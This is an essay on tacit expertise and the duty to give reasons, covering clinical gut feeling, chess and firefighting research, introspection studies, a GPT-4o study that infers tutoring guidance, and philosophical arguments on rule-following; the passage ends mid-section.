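# Tacit expertise and the limits of giving reasons for expert judgment

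## What are tacit expertise and a duty to give reasons?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person shows in what they do but cannot fully state. Riding a bicycle is the standard example, and reading an X-ray or judging whether a patient can safely stand up are examples with more at stake. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the idea its modern form in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), which starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Many professionals with such knowledge also have a reason-giving duty, a legal or professional obligation to state reasons for a decision to the people it affects or to a reviewer. A doctor with this duty must give reasons even for a judgment she cannot fully explain. How much of her judgment those reasons capture is an old question, and it arises in a new form if AI systems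 come to decide in her place.

In *When caring becomes an art*, a study of how nurses develop an eye for their patients, a newly graduated nurse describes a small case of this kind. She had removed a woman's catheter. The woman had been lying down for perhaps two hours and wanted to get up to go to the toilet. Her eyes were fluttering. She answered the nurse, but the nurse did not think "she was present in her eyes", felt the walk was a bad idea, and asked her to sit down again. The woman fainted as soon as she sat down on the bed.

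The nurse told this story after the faint, and nobody collects the stories in which the patient walked to the toilet and back without trouble. For a count of hits and misses, we have to turn to primary care. In *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) studied 3,890 children and young people who saw a doctor in Flanders, Belgium. After each consultation, the doctor recorded a clinical impression, based on history and examination, and separately any gut feeling, defined as an intuitive sense that something was wrong even if the doctor was unsure why. Of the 3,369 children whose clinical assessment pointed to a mild illness, six later went into hospital with a serious infection. Doctors had recorded a gut feeling for two of these six and for 44 of the other 3,363, so the feeling was about 25 times as common among the children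 who were seriously ill. With only six such children, the estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82). About 22 of every 23 gut feelings in this group were false alarms.

Other researchers have had less encouraging results. In *Value of parental concern and clinician’s gut feeling*, doctors' sense that a child was seriously ill had limited prognostic value, especially when the doctors were trainees. But whether a feeling deserves trust is a separate question from whether the person who has it can explain it. The Flemish doctors' feeling carried some information, though they could not explain it at the time. This is intuitive expertise, meaning skilled judgment that a person reaches by recognising a situation, without being aware of any step-by-step reasoning.

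### Polanyi's account

Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, bases his explanation on a distinction between two kinds of awareness. A person has focal awareness of what she is attending to and subsidiary awareness of the clues she relies on to attend to it. Someone who gropes through the dark with a stick for the first time feels it jerk against his palm. With practice he stops noticing the jerks and feels the tip of the stick touching a wall. He now attends *from* the pressure in his hand *to* the object at the far end, and the object is what the pressure means to him. A doctor exploring a cavity with a probe does the same.

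We cannot experience some of the clues at all, such as the contraction of the eye muscles by which we judge distance. Others are at the edge of the visual field, and we could look straight at them if we chose. Polanyi gives an example. If you look at your finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper and move the finger back and forth, it seems to swell as it approaches, because the paper hides the surroundings that normally make its size look constant. Nobody looking at a finger in the ordinary way could have told you that the surroundings had this effect.

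Recognising a face has the same structure, and Polanyi had evidence of how far descriptions of a face fall short. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) reports that the British police built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, and that the composite picture was still only one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice, a man called Gold, and recognised him only after seeing a film of him walking about.

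Polanyi thought that medical diagnosis worked this way too. A student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the list is useless to her until she learns to apply it at the bedside. Héder retells Polanyi's story of a radiology class in *Knowing your robot*, an essay on Polanyi and artificial intelligence. The professor could not say explicitly what to look for in a lung X-ray and spoke in seemingly vague terms. The students learned to see it anyway, and proved it by picking out the right features on images whose correct reading they did not know beforehand.

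Polanyi's example of the surgeon is less convincing. In *Personal Knowledge* he argues that no diagram can convey how the organs lie packed together in three dimensions. Even a student with a map of a thousand thin slices through the body would, he says, have data that fully determine the arrangement without knowing the arrangement. But if the slices, with instructions for stacking them, determine where everything lies, it is hard to see why they don't count as a description of it. The student lacks the ability to use that description to picture the hidden side of an organ while cutting towards it. The example is good evidence that having a description is different from having a skill, but poor evidence that the arrangement itself can't be described.

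The nurse doesn't fit Polanyi's scheme neatly either. She was looking straight at her patient's eyes, so they were not a marginal clue. She lacked the words for what she saw, since "not present in her eyes" is about as close as English comes. Gascoigne and Thornton's account in *Tacit Knowledge* suits her better. They hold that a practitioner can convey tacit knowledge by demonstrating it in a particular setting, with words like "this" and "here" that mean something only to a person who is present. If a colleague had been at the bedside, the nurse could have said "look at her" and perhaps conveyed everything. Some of that is lost when she has to write it down for someone who wasn't there, which includes nearly everyone whose job is to read reasons.

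### Three ways of being unable to say

People who say that expertise "cannot be articulated" may mean any of three things. Articulating expertise means putting what guides a judgment into words, rules or symbols, and it matters a good deal who is supposed to do this and when.

The modest claim is that the expert cannot now state what they know. Polanyi's favourite laboratory evidence supports only this claim. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when questioned they could not identify which syllables they were. The experimenters had chosen the syllables and could list them, so what the subjects knew tacitly could still be stated.

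A larger claim is that nobody has yet stated what the expert knows. Further research can overturn this claim. Polanyi concedes as much for physical skills. Motion studies may identify muscular acts that an athlete performs but cannot name, and he claims only that the athlete could perform them before the study. Elicitation is the general term for methods by which others draw out what an expert knows, through structured interviews or by studying the expert's decisions. Van den Bruel and colleagues studied decisions when they searched their records for what had triggered the doctors' gut feelings. Drowsiness, abnormal breathing, weight loss and a history of convulsions all contributed, as did a parent's concern that the illness was unlike earlier ones, which multiplied the odds of a gut feeling by about 36.

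That is real progress in articulation, but the recorded features accounted for only about a third of the variation in gut feelings. The rest may be expertise that nobody has yet described, noise, or differences between doctors, and the figures cannot separate these. A clue that a doctor can name may also depend on someone else's tacit knowledge. In the interviews for *Signs and symptoms in children with a serious infection*, a paediatrician who had treated a two-month-old with meningitis recalled that the mother had said she did not know the child like that, a remark he found telling. The mother is probably no better able than the nurse to say what she saw.

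The Flemish data also suggest that the boundary between what doctors can and cannot explain shifts during their careers. For every additional year of experience, a doctor was about 5% less likely to report a gut feeling separate from the clinical assessment. Van den Bruel and colleagues suspect that the features which trigger the feeling in junior doctors gradually become part of senior doctors' conscious reasoning. If they are right, some expertise that seems impossible to put into words can be explained once a doctor has more experience. The study of 8,394 English children in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* fits this explanation, because the feeling was associated with signs any doctor can name, such as pallor, wheeze and crackles in the chest. Nurses report the opposite pattern. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills* reviews literature in which senior nurses "just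 know" while the vital signs are still normal, and novices depend on the numbers. Those are nurses' accounts of themselves, though, whereas the Flemish doctors recorded their feelings before they knew how the child would fare.

The boldest claim is that nobody could ever state it. Polanyi does make this claim, in the form that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". His best illustration is the bicycle, precisely because the physics is so simple. A rider who tips to one side must steer into a curve on that side, and the radius of the curve should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. With the constant filled in from elementary mechanics, for small angles,

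r ≈ v² / (g·α)

where r is the radius, v the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and α the angle in radians. At 5 metres per second and a tilt of a tenth of a radian, about six degrees, the radius comes to roughly 25 metres. So somebody has stated the rule, and it helps no one to stay upright. A learner has to absorb it into her balance before it does any work, and Polanyi concludes that all explicit knowledge depends in this way on someone's tacit grasp of how to apply it (an argument with a close relative in philosophy, the regress of rules).

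Even if he is right that every statement relies on a tacit grasp of how to apply it, this does less to excuse experts from giving reasons than it seems to. The tax code relies on such a grasp too, and nobody thinks a tax inspector may therefore keep her grounds to herself. The claim implies that nothing can be stated completely, but it doesn't settle how much a surgeon or a judge could usefully say. To judge that, we need to know whether the expert lacks the words or whether nobody has the knowledge. A skilled interviewer may be able to help an expert find the words, but filling a gap in everyone's knowledge takes research, and a person who must decide this afternoon cannot wait for it.

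### What reasons are for

A judge who decides a case writes an opinion. An official who refuses a permit sends a letter with the grounds, and a doctor who sends a feverish child home makes a note and tells the parents what to watch for. These duties to give reasons serve several purposes. Writing the grounds down disciplines the decider, who may notice that they are weak. The reasons also let the person affected accept the decision, contest it, or do something different next time. They give a reviewer, such as an appeal court or a senior colleague, something to examine. They also guide later cases, because whoever gives a ground is under some pressure to apply it when the same facts come up again.

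Suppose the nurse had written in the chart: "Did not walk patient to toilet. Eyes fluttering, poor contact." The entry is true and useful. Once the patient has come round, she can learn from it why the nurse stopped her, and the colleague on the next shift will look at her carefully before helping her up. But plenty of drowsy patients flutter their eyes and walk well, and the entry leaves out most of the nurse's judgment, including how this fluttering differed from sleepiness, how much the two hours in bed counted, and what about the patient's eyes made her seem absent even though she answered questions.

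How much the omission matters depends on what the entry is for. It is probably enough for the patient. It is rough as guidance, since a ward that kept every patient with fluttering eyes in bed would keep far too many there. It is weakest for review. Reasons are assessable when the person who receives them can check whether they are good, and a senior colleague can only partly assess the nurse's entry. She can agree that poor contact is a sound reason for caution, but she cannot tell from the chart whether the contact was poor. She has to trust the nurse's observation or look at the patient herself while the signs are still visible.

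She also has to assume that the entry gives the real cause of the nurse's decision. An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the decision, and a justification can be sound without being faithful. Critics of judicial opinions have pressed this problem hard. The nurse may have reacted to the patient's colour or breathing and only afterwards come to believe, sincerely, that it was the eyes. Lazarus and McCleary's subjects did not know which syllables they were responding to, and nothing in the chart would show whether the nurse was similarly unaware of what she had responded to.

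A duty of this kind could one day fall on a superhuman delegate, an AI system that outperforms all humans in a field and has authority to make decisions in it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a genie, which carries out one command and then waits for the next, from a sovereign, which acts on an open-ended mandate. People can ask a genie for its reasons before giving it another command, but a sovereign does not stop between decisions, so anyone who wants its reasons has to write that requirement into the mandate.

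## Why can experts not say all that they know?

Much of the research on expertise began with chess, where players have ratings and an experimenter can show the same position to a master and a beginner. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how masters and weaker players chose their moves. He found little difference in how many moves they considered or how far they looked ahead, but the masters spent their time on better moves. The masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly from memory after seeing it for five seconds.

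In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player saw a position from a real game for five seconds and then set it up on an empty board. When the position had 24 to 26 pieces, the master put about 16 on the right squares at his first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. Chase and Simon then scattered the pieces at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

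The master therefore had no better memory than the others for chess pieces as such. Chase and Simon proposed that he saw groups of pieces where the beginner saw single ones. People can hold only about five items in short-term memory, but if each item is a familiar group of four or five pieces, five items cover 20 pieces or more. Chase and Simon called such a group a chunk. They used the players' pauses to separate chunks, counting two pieces as part of the same chunk if less than two seconds passed between them. A common estimate is that a master has stored about 50,000 chunks.

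These are patterns that recur across many games. In a further test, the master recognised four of nine positions as coming from games he knew, but this hardly helped him (he placed 83% of the pieces correctly in those four and 79% in the rest). Three players is a very small sample. Researchers who later pooled several experiments also found that strong players keep some advantage on random boards, but this isn't a serious problem for the theory, since a random arrangement will contain a few familiar groups by accident.

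A chess master can usually explain why a move is good, but he finds it much harder to explain why he thought of it, because the recognition is over before he can observe it. Chase and Simon believed that players start by working things out slowly and consciously and later see them at a glance. The Flemish doctors seemed to move in the opposite direction, as their gut feelings turned into reasons they could state. Perhaps both happen. A doctor has to convince colleagues and parents, so it helps her to put a hunch into words, whereas naming a pattern doesn't help a chess player win. Even a master who could observe all his patterns would need more than 800 hours to describe 50,000 of them at one a minute.

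### Decisions that do not feel like decisions

The psychologist Gary Klein had a research grant to study decisions when he first interviewed a fire chief. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), the chief warned him that the interview would be short, saying that he made no decisions and just followed protocol.

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back over it to find points where the officer could have acted differently, and identified 156 across all the incidents. Officers weighed options against each other at only 18 of these points, eight of them in one fire at an oil pumping station that took almost a week to contain.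 At 127 points, the officer recognised a familiar situation and took the action it required. Most of the 156 decisions took less than a minute.

Klein and his colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. A commander arrives at a burning house and sees it as a certain type of fire. Because he knows the type, he knows which signs to watch, what should happen next, what he can hope to achieve and what crews normally do. The normal action is the first option that occurs to him. According to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, the model's most important claim is that experience can make this first option plausible. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying it out in this building. If he foresees a problem, he changes the plan or thinks of another, so he considers options one at a time, without ranking them. He keeps comparing the fire with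 what he expected. If it behaves differently, he may have mistaken the type and has to look again.

One of the 1988 cases shows what happens when the expectations fail. An officer led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the seat of the fire at the back, and turned a hose on it. The water had less effect than it should have, so he backed off and tried again. The house was getting intensely hot and was very quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire had been in the basement.

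The officer attributed his order to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues thought he had reacted to a mismatch between this fire and the ones he knew, in which heat, noise and the effect of water went together. He could notice that the fire was unusual without knowing where it was. Their explanation is more useful than his, because another officer can learn from it to worry about a hot, quiet room. The standard rules would not have taught this lesson. Any novice can follow a rule to leave a building that is about to collapse, but it is hard to recognize when the rule applies.

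But the mismatch is the researchers' inference, and nobody can check it now. The interviewers also had to infer many of the 156 decision points, and sometimes suggested options that the officer had never thought of. They did not formally test whether two coders would classify the same decision the same way. In their favour, they looked first for signs of deliberate comparison and considered other explanations only when they found none, which should have made the result they got less likely.

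### What people say when someone asks them why

Klein's method relies on what people report about their own thinking. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives strong grounds for distrusting such reports. Its best example is an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. One solution was to fasten a weight to a cord and set it swinging. Most people didn't think of this until Maier, walking around the room, casually brushed a cord into motion. They then typically solved the problem within 45 seconds.

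When Maier asked participants how the idea had come to them, they said that it had just dawned on them or that it was the only thing left to try. A psychology professor described a vision of monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, which was the real hint. Some participants had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which was a useless hint. All of these participants credited the useless hint and denied that the moving cord had helped.

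In the best known of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewers suggested it. In another study, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the related word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Students said they had named Tide because it was the best-known brand or because their mothers used it.

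Nisbett and Wilson concluded from this that people explain their own choices by working out what would plausibly cause them, much as an outsider would. Their explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Otherwise, they sincerely name a different cause. Research on bystanders fits this account. People are less likely to help a stranger in distress when others are present, but they deny that the others influenced them. Outsiders who hear a description of the experiments also predict that other people's presence will make no difference.

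If the same is true of experts, a stated reason can be medically sound and still misdescribe how the expert reached the judgment. The nurse's chart entry would be an example if something other than the eyes had alarmed her.

How far this applies to experts is uncertain. Shoppers who choose between identical stockings have no good reason to report, while a cardiologist often has one. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. Critics soon objected to some of the statistical tests, and a reanalysis of one related study found clear evidence that people did have access to their mental processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that writers are wrong to use the stockings study to discredit introspection. The dispute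 has lasted partly because little systematic work followed. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called the 1977 article perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but found no research programme that continued its work.

The most useful reply came from Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who also worked on the chess experiment. They distinguished between saying what you are thinking while you do a task and explaining afterwards why you did it. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 aloud may say "six tens are sixty, six sevens are forty-two, a hundred and two". She can report those steps accurately because they passed through her attention, and an experimenter can compare them with her pauses and mistakes. But when someone tries to explain why she liked the stockings on the right, the cause may never have entered her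 attention.

This reply holds for the steps an expert takes consciously. A doctor's notes made while she works through possible diagnoses are better evidence of how she decided than a letter she writes after a complaint, provided that talking or writing as she works doesn't change the decision. But the reply doesn't hold for recognition. The woman who multiplied 17 by 6 cannot say how she knew that six sevens are forty-two. Wilson and Dunn's review *Self-Knowledge* includes perception and motor learning among the processes inaccessible to consciousness, and intuitive expertise depends heavily on both.

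### Which of it could be written down

The psychological evidence explains why an expert can't report what she recognises, but not whether someone else could write it down. The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, according to what prevents it from being written down.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but don't. They may be keeping it secret, have too much of it to list, or not realise that the other person lacks it. Collins studied physicists who were trying to copy a new type of laser in the 1970s and found that nobody managed it from published papers alone. One obstacle was that a wire inside the laser had to be short. The physicists who had working lasers hadn't always known that this mattered, but once somebody did, they could write it down in a sentence.

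Somatic tacit knowledge depends on how human bodies and brains work. An engineer can build a machine that uses equations to balance a bicycle, but a human rider can't calculate quickly enough to use them. The chess master's patterns are arguably somatic knowledge too, since a computer could search a list of 50,000 patterns in an instant, but no player could consult it during a game.

Experts may be unable to use a description of their own skill, but this may not matter for a duty to give reasons. An engineer investigating a bicycle crash can check the rider's speed and angle against the equations for balance without being able to ride. If researchers could describe what an experienced radiologist responds to in an X-ray, the description might be useless for training radiologists but still help a hospital review their decisions.

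Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, 2026), and a person picks it up by living or working there. It includes knowing how to ride in traffic, such as when to insist on your right of way and when a driver's glance means he'll let you through. Collins doubts that anyone knows how to write this knowledge down. The customs differ from city to city and change over time, and anyone using a written list of them would already need to know when to make exceptions.

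There is some indirect evidence that tacit knowledge has a collective element. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts, including patents, academic papers and short stories. They trained one set of models to predict the judgments from explicit criteria, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives, and a second set on the texts and judgments themselves. In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, the explicit criteria captured at least 85% of the preferences that the second set could predict. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they captured between 61% and 85%. The shortfall tended to be larger in fields where more people took part in judging (a correlation of 0.46), as one would expect if groups develop tastes that no member can fully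 explain.

Spangher and colleagues are right not to claim that this shortfall is tacit knowledge, because a reviewer's preference for a certain kind of paper is not a skill and may only reflect fashion. Still, applicants whose grant proposals were rejected as "not quite exciting enough" will recognise the problem.

### What other people can draw out

Programmers discovered in the 1970s and 1980s how hard it is to get rules out of experts. They were building expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions by applying a large set of if-then rules, and only the specialists could supply the rules. An interviewer would ask a doctor how she chose an antibiotic, turn her answers into rules and test the program on real cases. When it recommended something foolish, she would see the mistake at once and remember an exception she had not thought to mention. The interviewer would add the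 exception and test the program again. Programmers called this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

Programming computers with rules worked best where experts could already state what they knew. According to an essay in Communications of the ACM, computers could reason in expert systems and play chess long before they could recognise objects or voices, because programmers had no conscious theory of perception to turn into rules. Computers became good at perception only when researchers could give them large collections of labelled examples.

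The doctor's corrections suggest a better way to question experts, since people can often tell that an answer is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks. To measure what experts leave out, educators who study surgical training have carefully interviewed several surgeons about the same operation, combined their answers into one list of actions and decisions, and compared the list with what a single surgeon tells trainees. The single surgeon typically omits a large share of the list, and is more likely to omit a decision than a physical action. At least some of the omitted steps can be put into words, since other surgeons described them.

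In the early 1990s Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter adapted Klein's interviews with firefighters for nurses in neonatal intensive care. Experienced nurses could sometimes tell that a premature baby was developing an infection before tests confirmed it, and they attributed this to intuition. The interviewers went through particular cases with them step by step, asking what they had noticed at each point. The nurses then named concrete signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature at the time.

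A good interviewer can draw out knowledge that an expert couldn't have volunteered, and some of it may be new to the whole profession. The interviews can't show whether a sign is reliable, because that would take records of babies who stayed well. They also can't rule out Nisbett and Wilson's worry that a nurse who remembers a baby as pale may have reacted to something else.

### Inferring the guidance from behaviour

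Interviews are slow, and they still depend on experts finding the words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could work out what experts do from examples of their behaviour. The study used a collection of 700 tutoring conversations with pupils in the first five years of American primary school. Each ends with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert maths teacher would have given. In one, a pupil is asked how many cookies Mike has left if he has four and eats three, and answers ten. The novice says it was a good try and awards a point. The expert suggests drawing four cookies and erasing the three Mike eats.

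The researchers who collected the conversations had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned what they said into a three-step framework. A tutor should infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it, each from a list of options. Cho and colleagues treated this framework as the best that the experts could do in their own words. They then gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It produced eight instructions, which included acknowledging the pupil's effort at the start, asking questions that lead the pupil to the mistake, and ending with encouragement.

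In a first study, GPT-4o wrote replies to pupils in 122 other conversations using different guidance, and also scored the replies from 0 to 10. Replies written with guidance inferred from conversations scored about 0.25 points higher than those written with the experts' stated framework, and about 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies. When GPT-4o wrote guidance without seeing any conversations, that guidance did no better than the experts' framework.

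The second study was a preregistered experiment with human novices. Cho and colleagues recruited people online who had never tutored maths, divided them into five groups, and had each person answer five pupils. After exclusions, each group had 85 to 99 members. The researchers measured how far the novices' replies fell short of an expert's reply to the same pupil, again on a ten-point scale.

| Guidance the novices received | Novices | Points behind the expert | 95% confidence interval |
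|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 | 0.13 to 1.56 |
| Stated by experts in interviews | 87 | 0.43 | −0.28 to 1.13 |
| From the model, without conversations | 85 | 0.48 | −0.24 to 1.21 |
| From the model, with conversations, limited to three steps | 94 | 0.46 | −0.25 to 1.18 |
| From the model, with conversations, any number of steps | 91 | −0.09 | −0.78 to 0.61 |

The novices in the last row scored about as well as the experts, although the interval is too wide to show that they were equal. They scored 0.52 points higher than the group with the experts' own framework, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

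The advantage was almost entirely in how caring the replies were. The two groups differed by 0.82 points on that measure but did not differ significantly on usefulness. Cho and colleagues looked for the reason and found that about 60% of replies in the successful group opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% in the group whose guidance came from the model without conversations. The experts' framework mentioned encouragement, but only as one of many options.

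That weakens the claim that the language model had found something the experts could not say. Any of those tutors could have told a novice to begin with a kind word, and the interview framework shows that they had thought of it. The missing knowledge looks relational in Collins's sense, since the experts, or the people who wrote up their interviews, did not see what a beginner needed to hear first. A plain list of instructions may also be easier to follow than a menu, whoever writes it.

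Another comparison makes the result look even more modest. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write replies using ordinary tips on correcting students, taken from the websites of two American colleges. The overall scores did not differ significantly from those with guidance inferred from the experts. The inferred guidance did lead to more useful replies, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, so GPT-4o had learned something about teaching maths that the general tips lacked. The novices never received the general tips, so nobody knows whether they would have done as well with them.

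GPT-4o, a language model, scored the replies. As a check, eight experienced tutors rated 40 of them, and their ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's on caring (a correlation of 0.79) but less well on usefulness (0.54), which matters more to a child struggling with subtraction. The main results held when other recent models did the scoring or repeated the first study from start to finish, but an older, weaker model extracted nothing helpful. The study covers one subject and a few minutes of training, and it didn't measure whether any pupil learned more.

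Even so, the experiment supports a conclusion that the neonatal interviews had already made likely, that someone else may be able to put into words what an expert cannot. A hospital or school can therefore keep investigating what its best people do even when they cannot explain it themselves. Explaining a single decision is harder. If a parent asks why the tutor gave her daughter a particular answer, eight instructions distilled from 320 other conversations may not faithfully explain it, even if they describe good tutoring very well.

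## Can a statement of reasons ever be complete?

The parent could keep asking for reasons. The tutor might say that she began with praise because the girl was discouraged, and that she could tell because the girl had stopped writing. But children also stop writing when they are thinking, so the parent could ask what was different this time. Each answer raises another question, and several philosophers have argued that this would happen however articulate the tutor was. Their argument, the regress of rules, is almost two centuries older than Polanyi's version, the claim that no knowledge is wholly explicit.

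If a hospital gave its junior doctors the rule "admit the patient if she looks seriously unwell" and asked them to write down everything that guided each admission, the regress would arise.

1. A rule is general, so a doctor who applies it has to judge whether the patient in front of her falls under it.
2. A complete statement of her reasons would include whatever guides that judgment.
3. If she states what guides it, she states another general rule, about which patients count as seriously unwell.
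4. By step 1, applying this new rule takes a further judgment, and by step 2 a complete statement would include what guides that one too.
5. The same is true of every rule she adds, and she can add only finitely many.
6. Her statement therefore ends with a rule that she applies by a judgment she has not put into words.

"Seriously unwell" is the doubtful term, so the hospital adds that a patient is seriously unwell if she is drowsy or breathing fast. The doctors then disagree about who is drowsy, so the hospital defines a drowsy patient as one who doesn't open her eyes when someone speaks to her in a normal voice. Now a doctor has to decide how loud a normal voice is on a noisy ward, and whether a flutter of the eyelids counts as opening them. Even a numerical limit on breathing, say 25 breaths a minute, requires judgment, because a healthy patient who has just climbed the stairs may exceed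 it. The rule needs an exception for recent exertion, and someone has to judge what is recent.

These judgments differ greatly in difficulty, which the numbered steps don't show. Seeing that a stranger is seriously unwell takes years of practice, whereas anyone with a watch can count breaths. The hospital has replaced a judgment that few people can make or check with several that most people can. It may have lost some accuracy if its experienced doctors were responding to something other than drowsiness and breathing. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the patients, not on the regress.

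### Knowing the rule and using it

Kant, in *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), argued that general instructions for applying rules would themselves be rules, so a person would need judgment to apply them. He concluded that judgment is a talent that people can use but no school can teach. He wrote that a doctor, a judge or a statesman may know the rules of their profession well enough to teach them and still blunder when applying them.

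Kant's conclusion goes further than his argument. If no rule can supply judgment, nobody can teach it by rules alone, but medical schools don't try to. Their students examine patients, commit to a diagnosis and hear from a senior doctor what they missed. Kant accepted that examples sharpen judgment, though he thought they could not make up for a lack of talent.

Kant's version concerns deciding whether a case falls under a rule. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Carroll constructed a regress that arises even when nobody doubts that the case falls under the rule. His Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He then challenges Achilles to make him accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles replies that if the two statements are true, the conclusion must be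 true. The Tortoise agrees and has Achilles write this down as an extra premise, but still doesn't draw the conclusion. So Achilles needs another premise, that if all three are true the conclusion must be true, and then another. Months later Achilles's notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise expects several million more steps. In their introduction to the dialogue, also titled *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note that it received no reply in Carroll's lifetime, although logicians had responded at once to a puzzle he published the year before.

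A doctor who behaved like the Tortoise would agree that the hospital should admit anyone who breathes more than 25 times a minute without having exerted themselves. He would agree that a particular patient has been lying still and is breathing 30 times a minute. Then he would send her home. Adding a rule that doctors must admit patients who meet the protocol's conditions would not help, because he would agree with that too and still send her home. Sharper definitions, which helped with "drowsy", would not help either. People would conclude that something was wrong with the doctor, not that the protocol was incomplete.

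In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) made Carroll's puzzle part of a larger attack on the idea that to act intelligently is to consider some truths and then act on them. He imagined a good chess player who tells a stupid opponent every tactical maxim he knows. The opponent learns them by heart and still plays badly, because the right maxim doesn't occur to him when he needs it, or it does and he can't see how to apply it. Ryle argued that people can also consider a maxim well or badly, so if doing anything well first required considering a truth well, nobody could ever start.

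Unlike Kant, who spoke of a talent, Ryle spoke of a skill that people acquire through practice and correction, and he didn't think it mysterious. He held that we can always explain in principle why a skilled person tends to succeed, and that we can extract principles by studying people who cook, fish or argue well. Yet he also wrote that experts "can only show what they know". The two remarks are compatible because learning a description of a skill, such as the equations for balancing a bicycle, need not give anyone the skill.

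Ryle added that giving good advice takes abilities of its own, to abstract, to express and to impress. If a hospital ranked its doctors by their written reasons, the ranking would therefore partly reflect how well they write.

### Who decides what the rule requires?

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises a different problem: what makes one application of a rule correct and another wrong. A teacher trains a pupil to write down a series by adding two. The pupil does well as far as 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, he says that he went on in the same way. His earlier work fits "add two up to 1,000 and four after that" just as well as it fits "add two". The teacher can explain further, but he may take her explanation in an unexpected way too. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of following a rule that isn't a matter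 of interpreting it. People with similar training come to react alike, and they call an application correct or incorrect against the background of that shared practice.

Thornton (2006), in *Tacit knowledge as the unifying factor in evidence based medicine*, applies this kind of argument to clinical work. He finds a role for tacit knowledge even in the use of research evidence, which might seem the easiest part of medicine to make fully explicit. On this view, a better guideline can reduce disagreement among doctors, but they still depend on their training to recognise what counts as following it.

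The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a more limited conclusion in *The Concept of Law* (1961). If a by-law bans vehicles from a park, officials need no further rule to see that it covers an ordinary car. Roller skates or a child's electric toy car are harder, and judges can't always settle such cases with rules of interpretation, because those rules also contain general words that need interpreting. Hart called this the open texture of legal rules. Every rule has a core of plain cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, and the lack of a further rule causes trouble only in the fringe. Even a numerical limit has doubtful cases. It is unclear, for example, how a limit of twenty-five breaths a minute applies to a newborn baby, who normally breathes faster than that.

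Hart traced part of the difficulty to the people who make rules. The council that banned vehicles from the park wanted to keep it quiet and safe, but never considered how much quiet it would give up for a child in a toy car. An official who meets the child has to settle that question for the first time. If Hart is right, what is missing from the official's reasons may not be tacit knowledge, since there was nothing to know until he chose. Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, thought that even hard cases usually have a right answer for the judge to find. But an official who says he knows from long experience what the by-law requires may have recognised an existing answer or made a new policy.

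### Does using knowledge require a further rule?

In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) reject Ryle's distinction, arguing that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. On their view, a woman who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride.

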